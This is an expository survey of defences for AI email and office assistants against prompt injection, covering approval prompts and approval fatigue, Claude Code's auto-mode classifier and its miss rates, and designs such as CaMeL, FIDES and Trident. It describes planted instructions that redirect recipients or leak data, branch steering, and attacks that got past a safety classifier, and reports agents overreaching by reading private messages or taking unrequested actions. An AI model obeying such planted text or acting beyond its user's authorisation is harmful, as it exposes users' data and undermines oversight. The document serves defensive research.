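Some of the limits described above still depend on a person. Progent blocks a hostile request for wider permissions only if someone refuses it, and Meta's Rule of Two allows an assistant to have all three risky properties if a person approves its actions. When an action needs confirmation, the software shows the user the tool call the model has written and waits for approval before running it.

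Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation prompts are a fairly small burden for the user of an email assistant. The user has just asked for something, so they expect the assistant to act and will usually be willing to look over the result. On a desktop, checking a draft takes little work. The user also has information that no filter can have, such as which Alex the message is for, so the same prompt can catch an honest mistake or an attack. An assistant that runs commands on a computer, however, would ask the user to confirm many commands that a non-expert wouldn't understand.

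### What an approval covers

The developer first decides which tool calls need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, separates tools that read from tools that write, such as those that create an invitation or delete a file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have a mail assistant ask the user before it sends, moves or deletes messages.

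The confirmation prompt has to show what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient from the software's records rather than relying on the agent's description. If any of these changes after the user has approved the call, the software should check again. Otherwise it may run an action the user didn't approve.

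Approvals can also differ in how long they last. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one option that covers a single action and another that covers all later actions on a website, except a few sensitive ones such as downloading a file. A lasting approval to send email is far broader than approval of one draft, because it covers recipients and text the user has not seen, including any that an attacker chooses.

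A confirmation request can let the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details before the action runs. A user could then correct a wrong address instead of rejecting the whole email.

### Each action, a whole plan or only the risky actions

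An agent that asks about every action gives the user the most control, but also the most prompts to answer. A developer can instead have the agent ask the user to approve a plan once. In the older version of Claude's browser extension, Claude lists the websites it intends to use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it, but asks again before taking sensitive actions or departing from the plan.

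People seem to read plans more critically than requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3 percent of the single actions it asks them to approve. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. A plan also can't show text that the assistant hasn't written yet, so someone who approves "read today's calendar, then email my boss" has not checked the email.

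The other option is to ask only about actions above some level of risk, as judged by a model or a set of rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with asking every time. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one group, participants were asked about every action. In another, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. In the third, participants set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

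| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The model asked participants to confirm all seven unrequested actions, so any that went ahead in its group did so because a participant approved them. Better detection of risky actions would not have helped. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually approved the actions. Yan's evidence that the rules did worse than approving every action is stronger than the evidence that they did worse than the model. Recruitment for the rules group also continued after random assignment ended.

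Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 let it read private messages it did not need for the task.

### Approving by habit

People learned to click through prompts long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2012 that found people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and that few paid attention to the permissions a phone app requested at installation. For agents, this problem is called approval fatigue. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider it a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

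Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the August announcement puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one normal prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

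The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone about to send an email from their own account. An email is also easier to judge than a command. Still, if the user has to approve each message before the assistant moves it, tidying one neglected inbox could easily produce more than 50 prompts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The study warns against systems that learn what to permit from a user's past approvals, because those approvals may reflect the user's fatigue.

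Other users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged, flagging approvals that look careless, and dropping productivity targets that reward approving requests. But friction makes reviewing more work and may lead more people to turn the prompts off. Attackers can also exploit fatigue. The Singapore Consensus describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary.

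Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that voice interfaces make actions even harder to review. A listener cannot look back over a list of recipients, or notice text that the assistant never reads aloud, as in SafeBreach's second attack on Gemini.

### What a careful reader can miss

Even a careful user might miss private data hidden in a draft with invisible characters. A request can also look harmless because the reason to refuse it came several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the filename are all acceptable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

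The proposed remedy is attribution, which means showing the user what data led to each action. Hossain and colleagues tested it with 80 volunteers, who judged requests involving email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
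|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, with the relevant steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the steps may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Linking made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps: the group with the log and the group with the linked version each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, 20 approvals a day would take about 11 minutes. Real users also see far fewer hostile requests than these volunteers did, so they have more reason to stop checking.

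### Why attribution is hard to make reliable

The simplest method is to have the assistant name its sources. Claude's answers, for example, include links to the emails it used. But an attacker who controls the model may also control what it cites. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention that email.

Hossain and colleagues therefore use separate software to record what the agent reads and writes. If the agent reads several sources before writing a file, the software treats the file as derived from all of them, even if the agent didn't use them all. This avoids missing a sensitive source but gives the user more to check. An assistant that reads 40 emails before drafting a reply would produce a list of 40 possible sources. To narrow the list to the one email that mattered, the software would have to work out how the model used the text, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say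 is difficult to do robustly.

The record can also have gaps. In tests with scripted violations, the software detected 86 percent of those that depended on earlier steps. It detected 75 percent when attacks were adapted to the software, and 64 percent when part of the record was missing.

A clear explanation may also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when the explanation is wrong, but they say this should be tested.

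### A classifier in the user's place

Since people approve nearly everything, Anthropic now has a model do most of the reviewing in Claude Code. In auto mode, read-only actions and edits to files within the project normally run without a check. A classifier examines most other actions, including commands and web requests, and can block them.

1. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
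2. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
3. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence its decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Separate probes check the tool results.

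The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, not just whether it relates to the task. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else. In its March post, Anthropic gave these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data thefts missed (1,000) |
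|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might, for instance, treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

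In the August announcement's comparison of auto mode with human testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Outside testers have also attacked auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helped. Automatic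 review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with the reviewer in Codex. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

### From coding to email

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, but noted that its published data was specifically for Claude Code. Anthropic lets edits within a coding project skip the classifier because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. Email lacks this safeguard because a sent message can't be restored to an earlier version.

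The classifier's limited input could also be a bigger problem. Anthropic accepts that, without tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. If the user asked the agent to reply with whatever information the sender wants, the classifier would see that request and the finished reply, but not the sender's message. It therefore could not check whether the reply gave more information than the sender asked for.

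Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a relevant default rule, under which a classifier blocks sensitive details in anything the agent sends to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. Applying this rule strictly to email would stop many legitimate replies, because people who delegate a reply rarely list what it should contain. But if the rule were applied loosely, an attacker could determine what the agent discloses from the mailbox by asking for it.

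The documentation also says the classifier respects limits stated in conversation, such as an instruction to wait for review, but can lose them when the software compacts the conversation. If the user needs a guarantee, it recommends a fixed rule that denies the action.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different automatic check on tasks that included email and calendars. It compares each action with the user's written restrictions and the recorded history of the files involved. Two small models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the check, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the check. But when part of the record was missing and the check blocked anything uncertain, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7 percent.

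### What Claude's users can approve

Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive*. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, but in auto mode it can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that "the check can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve each message can choose manual mode or, where available, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

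The opposite setting, "Always allow", can remove the automated check as well as the prompt. Anthropic says Cowork's auto mode does not screen tools with this setting unless the service's connector marks them as destructive. Organisations can decide whether their members may use the setting for tools that write.

Anthropic's advice to users is stricter than its defaults. The Cowork guide recommends manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages. It also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, because they can run when nobody is watching.

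## Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A developer can rely less on the user's approval by making the assistant choose its actions before it reads any outside text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. What the agent writes afterwards must also be safe, so it can't contain text that could mislead the agent later or links that carry private data. In a 2025 post about the paper, Willison takes this to mean assuming that anyone who gets malicious text into a prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls.

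The team doubts that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. It therefore describes six patterns for more limited agents, which stay protected even when an attack fools a model.

### Action selector

The developer writes a list of permitted actions, some with blanks to fill in. A mail assistant's list might include "show today's meetings" and "open the latest message from [contact]". The model reads the user's request, chooses an action and fills in any blanks. Software then runs the action and shows the result to the user, but never returns it to the model.

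The model never reads any emails, so they can't influence its choice. But an attacker can still deceive the user through the contents of the opened message.

This pattern excludes most of what people want from an executive assistant. The model cannot summarise a thread, draft a reply or find a message by its meaning. In a case study of an assistant that organises files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that most of the work shifts to designing the commands, and that the assistant mostly loses the flexible searching that language models are good at.

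### Plan-then-execute

Here the model may read the results of its actions, but only after it has committed to a plan.

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls, leaving blanks for information it doesn't have yet.
2. Software runs the calls in order.
3. The model uses the results to fill in the blanks in later calls. The software runs nothing that is not on the list.

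The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control flow as which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the information that goes into those calls and conditions. A fixed plan protects the control flow but not the data flow.

How much this helps depends on the tools in the plan. Even if the file assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command, a planted instruction could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, a plan for answering an email has to include searching the mailbox and replying to the sender. If the sender is the attacker, hidden text in the message could make the assistant search for extra information and conceal it in the reply without departing from the plan.

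The pattern also rules out tasks in which one result determines the next action. For example, an assistant cannot query a database, read the answer and then decide to run another query.

### Map-reduce

This pattern is named after a method for splitting a large computation across many machines. In the "map" step, a separate model with no tools that could do harm reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. In the "reduce" step, ordinary software combines the answers, or a model with tools acts on them after software has checked their format.

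Suppose the user asks the assistant to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and decides whether it is an invoice, and the assistant sends the files marked yes. An attacker could write a file that tricks its model into answering yes, but an ordinary invoice would also have been sent to accounts. The file cannot make the assistant open other files or write to anyone else. Similarly, when the assistant ranks job applicants this way, instructions hidden in a CV can improve that applicant's ranking but cannot make the model reject the other candidates.

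Isolated models only work for tasks that can be split into separate questions with short answers. They could pick out the emails about a project, but writing a paragraph on the project's status requires combining what those emails say.

### The dual model

Willison proposed a more general version in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. The system handles a request to summarise the latest email as follows.

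1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns it the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
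5. The privileged model writes a response containing the name `$VAR2`. The controller inserts the summary when it displays the response to the user.

The privileged model can therefore decide where a piece of text goes without reading it. For example, it could put `$VAR2` in the body of an email. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

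An attacker can still control the contents of the variables in a fixed plan. The quarantined model may write a false summary, hide private data it was given, or write instructions aimed at a colleague's assistant. If `$VAR2` is an email address taken from a message, the message's author may be able to choose the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an injection's remaining power as the ability to change a variable's value. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by labelling data and checking the labels before each tool call.

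Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. He warned that an attack could spread when developers feed one model's output into another, as they often do. The assistant might also still display text that persuades the user to paste private data into a hostile website, he noted.

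The privileged model cannot respond to anything in a message that falls outside the categories. If a sender unexpectedly asks for a signed form, a model that receives only the label "meeting request" or "other" cannot detect the request.

### Code-then-execute

The model can also write its plan as a computer program, which calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools. Unlike a simple list, a program can contain loops and conditions. For example, it could identify regular collaborators and message each one about a holiday, even though nobody knows in advance how many there are.

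Only the calls in the program can run, and only under the conditions it sets. Foerster and colleagues point out that a user or a security check can also inspect the program before it starts. Untrusted text can still affect the values in the program, including who counts as a regular collaborator.

An attacker can also exploit the conditions in a program. If a program accepts invitations whenever the quarantined model classifies the sender as a client, an outsider can get one accepted by falsely claiming to be a client, without adding any instruction to the program. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to prevent it in agents that operate a computer screen by checking the model's reading of the screen against the page's code and against a second model, but their attacks got past both checks.

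The program can only handle situations that the model anticipated when writing it. Like a fixed list, it fails when a message requires an entirely new action.

### Context minimisation

Most of these patterns trust the user's request, but users sometimes paste website text that contains hidden instructions. With context minimisation, the model first turns the request into something narrower, such as a database query. Software then deletes the original request from the model's context, and the model writes its answer from the query's results.

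The deleted text can no longer influence the answer directly, though it may already have distorted the query. The results may also contain planted instructions, so this pattern does little to protect against hostile email. The answer also cannot reflect details the query left out, such as a request to keep it brief. Willison wrote that he was slightly confused by this pattern.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

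### One request in three designs

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, and an outsider's invitation on today's calendar contains a planted instruction to send the schedule to another address as well. In the ordinary loop, the model reads that instruction before it decides what email to send, so it may add a second email or change the recipient.

With a fixed plan, the model first commits to two calls, `calendar.read(today)` and `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`. It then reads the calendar only to fill in the blank. The plan contains no second email, and the recipient's address is already set.

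In the two-model design, the privileged model has the controller store the calendar as `$VAR1`. It then has the quarantined model turn the calendar into a readable message, `$VAR2`, and sends `$VAR2` to John Doe. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

As a program, the plan might look like this:

```
events = calendar.read(today)
message = quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", events)
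email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

| Design | Who reads the calendar | What the planted instruction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | The model that chooses the actions | The actions, the recipient and the message |
| Fixed plan | The same model, after committing to its actions | The message |
| Dual model | A model without tools | The message |
| Program | A model without tools | The message |

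In the three protected designs, the attacker can still make the message omit a meeting, give the wrong time or add a request to approve a payment. The boss would receive the message from the user's own account.

The developer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software format the events. The planted text would then appear in its own event's entry but could not alter the others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant forwards three emails unchanged without any model reading them. The recipient's own assistant might still read the planted text.

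The recipient is safe only if the address comes from a trusted source. If the user says "my boss" and the assistant searches recent mail to find out who that is, a hostile message might affect the result. Looking the boss up in a contacts list that outsiders cannot edit would avoid this.

### When the next step depends on a message

Fixing the plan mainly hinders tasks whose next step depends on what a message says. Some of these tasks need only a simple choice, as in Costa and colleagues' example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. Their system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model but lets the model make restricted queries about that text.

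1. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers whether they contain a meeting request. Software permits only yes or no.
2. The planning model sees that answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planning model creates the event without reading them.

An attacker can cause a false yes and supply false details, but cannot turn the task into sending mail. The system could also offer a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

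Other requests are too open-ended for a menu. *Trident* (2026) describes a manager who forwards the user a caterer's email about a team event. The user asks the assistant to take care of whatever the caterer needs, pay from the team account and tell the manager when it is done. The assistant has to read the email to find out whether that means one payment, two payments or a reply about the food.

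A fixed plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to the content of the message. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to fetch sales figures from a billing service whose web address has since changed. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one that cannot revise its plan may repeat the failed call indefinitely. The original plan could include a fallback, but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible failure and that each extra branch gives an attacker another target.

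### How many tasks survive

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by how much the planning model needs to know. The workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, are closest to an executive assistant's job.

| Type of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model needs to read untrusted text | 47.5% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| A quarantined model can do the reading | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
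| The choice of actions depends on the text | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The workspace figures support Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view that an email assistant rarely needs outside text to choose its actions. But AgentDojo's designers chose the tasks, so the figures do not show how often real users delegate something like the caterer's email. The classification is also open to dispute. It puts 20 tasks in the bottom row, but *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six that require the agent to change its plan along the way. The difference may come from tasks that the agent could handle with a branch written in advance.

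Even a task that fits a fixed plan may fail, because planning without seeing the text is harder. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 75.0 percent of the workspace tasks, while FIDES completed 59.0 percent with its security rules enforced. By the team's classification, a perfect model could have completed about 95 percent under those rules. A stronger reasoning model, o1, did better across the suite.

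In tests for *Trident*, CaMeL completed 42.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 82.5 percent for an undefended agent. Only about 21 percent of the tasks require actions that depend on untrusted text, so part of the 40-point gap must have other causes, such as poorly written plans or CaMeL's restrictions on data.

Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to test the hard cases. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and each requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

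| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Tool Filter: chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL: writes a program at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT: starts with a plan but can revise it | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

CaMeL's score of zero is unsurprising because the team selected tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance. The results therefore don't show how common such tasks are.

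*Trident* introduces a similar benchmark, ReplanInject, in which outside text determines part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 7.4 percent of them with GPT-4.1 and 8.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It stopped every attack. The fixed plan was only part of the reason for the low completion rates. In 574 of the 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, with and without attacks, CaMeL's data rules blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information. A system with a fixed plan and looser data rules might have completed more tasks, but it would have provided less protection.

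Planning ahead works better than expected for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which normally look at the display before every click. Foerster and colleagues had a model write a complete program in advance, with checks and fallbacks for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on the AgentDojo benchmark, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

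The paper reports that this approach retained up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction. A task counted as a success if any of five programs worked. With one program per task, the rate was 28 percent, which is more relevant to an assistant that sends email.

### Controlled replanning

Several systems let the agent revise its plan but try to limit how much outside text can influence the revision. *IPIGuard* (2025) maps the tool calls and the information each one needs, then permits some new calls during the task. DRIFT uses one model to remove suspicious text and then another to decide whether to change the plan. On AgentDyn, DRIFT kept the attack success rate between 0.8 and 3.1 percent for three models, compared with 11.9 to 37.8 percent without a defence. Xiang and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker may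 still mislead DRIFT's models.

They recommend that any model judging a change of plan should receive only a structured description of the change, not the email or web page that prompted it. In the billing example, the description would show that the agent proposes replacing one web address with another. The model could then judge whether the new address suits the task without reading any persuasive text.

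*Trident*, from November 2026, quantifies how much influence outside text may have. It uses three models. One plans without reading untrusted text, one reads that text but cannot act, and one writes security policies from the user's request and other trusted information. Ordinary software, called the reference monitor, checks everything they produce.

The planning model can ask questions whose answers come from a fixed set. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. For the caterer's email, "Does this contain an invoice?" counts as one bit, and "Which of our three approved vendors sent it?" counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The software subtracts these bits from an influence budget, β. Outside text can also affect whether a call succeeds or fails, so the software subtracts that information from a feedback budget, σ.

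If everything else stays the same, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) visible courses of action. When the budgets β and σ are both zero, there is only one, so hostile text cannot change which calls the agent makes. It can still change text that the planning model never sees, such as the body of an email.

If an attacker plants new bank details in the caterer's email, the planning model might propose a payment to that account. The policy accepts only account numbers from the company's vendor records, so the software blocks the payment. The attacker might still get the agent to choose a different approved vendor or pay an inflated amount, up to the policy's cap.

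With attacks present, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 percent of ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. It asked the user for approval about once per task. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, though the testers in Anthropic's coding study were far less careful. If the user approved everything, only 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded, because the planning model proposed the attacker's action in fewer than 7 percent of runs.

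The budgets contributed little to these results because the researchers set them too high to stop anything. The researchers credit the protection to the policies, the user's review and hiding the text. The mathematical limit is also very loose for tasks like these. A typical run used at least 24 bits in total, enough to allow about 17 million courses of action. Each of those would still have to satisfy the company's overall policy, so the quality of that policy matters more than the number of possibilities.

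*Trident* also costs more to run, at $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject task compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent. It did worst on the 18 tasks in which a message determines which actions the agent should take, completing 22 to 41 percent of them under attack.

Training the model to resist injection avoids the loss of flexibility that comes with a fixed plan, but nothing outside the model limits what a successful attack can do. *SecPO* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B this way while still letting it read everything. The trained model completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same number as the untrained version. In one task, it found that a pair of shoes had a rating below the user's minimum, then chose a better pair within the budget.

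None of these methods can handle an instruction such as "Do what Jane's email says", which leaves the choice of actions to the email. *Trident* includes three such tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 14 to 28 percent of the time when the user approved every request. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify such instructions at the start, so that the assistant interrupts less often later.

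## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A fixed plan does not determine what an email says or, if the address comes from a message, who receives it. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, addresses both problems. It uses ordinary software to label each piece of data, carry the labels along as the assistant works, and check them before each tool call.

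### Labels and policies

A label records who may have written a piece of data (its integrity) and who may read it (its confidentiality). In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label. With ⊔ as the sign for combining, the rule is:

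- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U
- L ⊔ L = L, but L ⊔ H = H and H ⊔ H = H

A summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is therefore untrusted, even if the model ignored the untrusted one. The rule is cautious because software cannot easily determine which parts of the input influenced a model's output.

"Secret" is too crude a label for a mailbox, where the user may want to keep one message from competitors and another from colleagues. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the Microsoft paper that introduced FIDES, also describes labels that list the permitted readers. Anyone who may read the combined data must be on the list for every part of it. If Ana writes to the user and Ben, all three may read that email. If Carol writes only to the user, then only the user may read a summary of both emails. For data z made from x and y, with R standing for the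 permitted readers:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The software then checks the labels against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents two policies as sufficient for most practical cases.

- **Trusted action.** Nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to make the call, or any input that has to be trusted, such as the recipient.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data may already read it. A call that sends data d to recipients Q passes if Q ⊆ R(d).

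Calls without consequences, such as reading the calendar, always pass. Deleting a message passes only as a trusted action. Kolluri and colleagues let the assistant send data if the call is a trusted action or if the recipients are already allowed to read the data. A user can then share a private document with someone new, while an attacker who influences the decision can send people only what they may already read. This limits leaks but doesn't prevent all harm, since a false message made from public text would pass. A developer can require both conditions, but then the assistant can't send people anything they aren't already allowed to read.

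### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. In the dual-model design, planted text can still change the recipient's address. Willison, who invented that design, acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that this flaw was new to him.

If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting, CaMeL records where the address came from.

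1. The privileged model sees the request but no emails, and writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Extract Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "A reminder that we meet tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is software that carries out a program step by step, runs the code. CaMeL's interpreter is custom-built to record which values each new value depends on.
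3. When the email arrives, the interpreter attaches capabilities to it. These are tags that record the email's source and who may read it.
4. The quarantined model extracts the address, and its answer must have the form of an email address. Because `address` depends on `email`, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* describes each policy as a Python function that examines the call and its inputs, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
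6. If the address is one the user's policy trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

An attacker may still control the address, but can't remove the record of its origin. The design also improves privacy because the company that runs the planning model never needs to see the user's mail. Willison notes that a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

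### FIDES

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result. It also tracks a label for everything the model has read so far.

1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field. In an email, the date might be trusted and the body untrusted.
2. If showing a field to the planning model would make the record's label more restrictive, the software stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible, so the model can use them for planning.
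3. The model can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it.
4. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole record untrusted. From then on, the software blocks any call that requires a trusted decision.
5. When it blocks a call, it tells the model, which can look for another way to do the task.

FIDES can also label an answer with its type. A policy can then allow a yes or no from an outsider's email to influence an action, but not free text from the same email.

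The guarantee covers data that the assistant passes on directly. Someone who can see which tools the assistant uses may still learn something from its choices. If it emails a lawyer immediately after reading a private message, the timing alone could hint at what the message said. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would require blocking almost every action visible to outsiders once the assistant had read anything private.

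### Passing only restricted data types

A developer building an assistant for one job can avoid much of this machinery. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a written instruction. Free text stays in variables that the privileged model cannot read.

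One of their three test cases is an assistant that arranges meetings by email.

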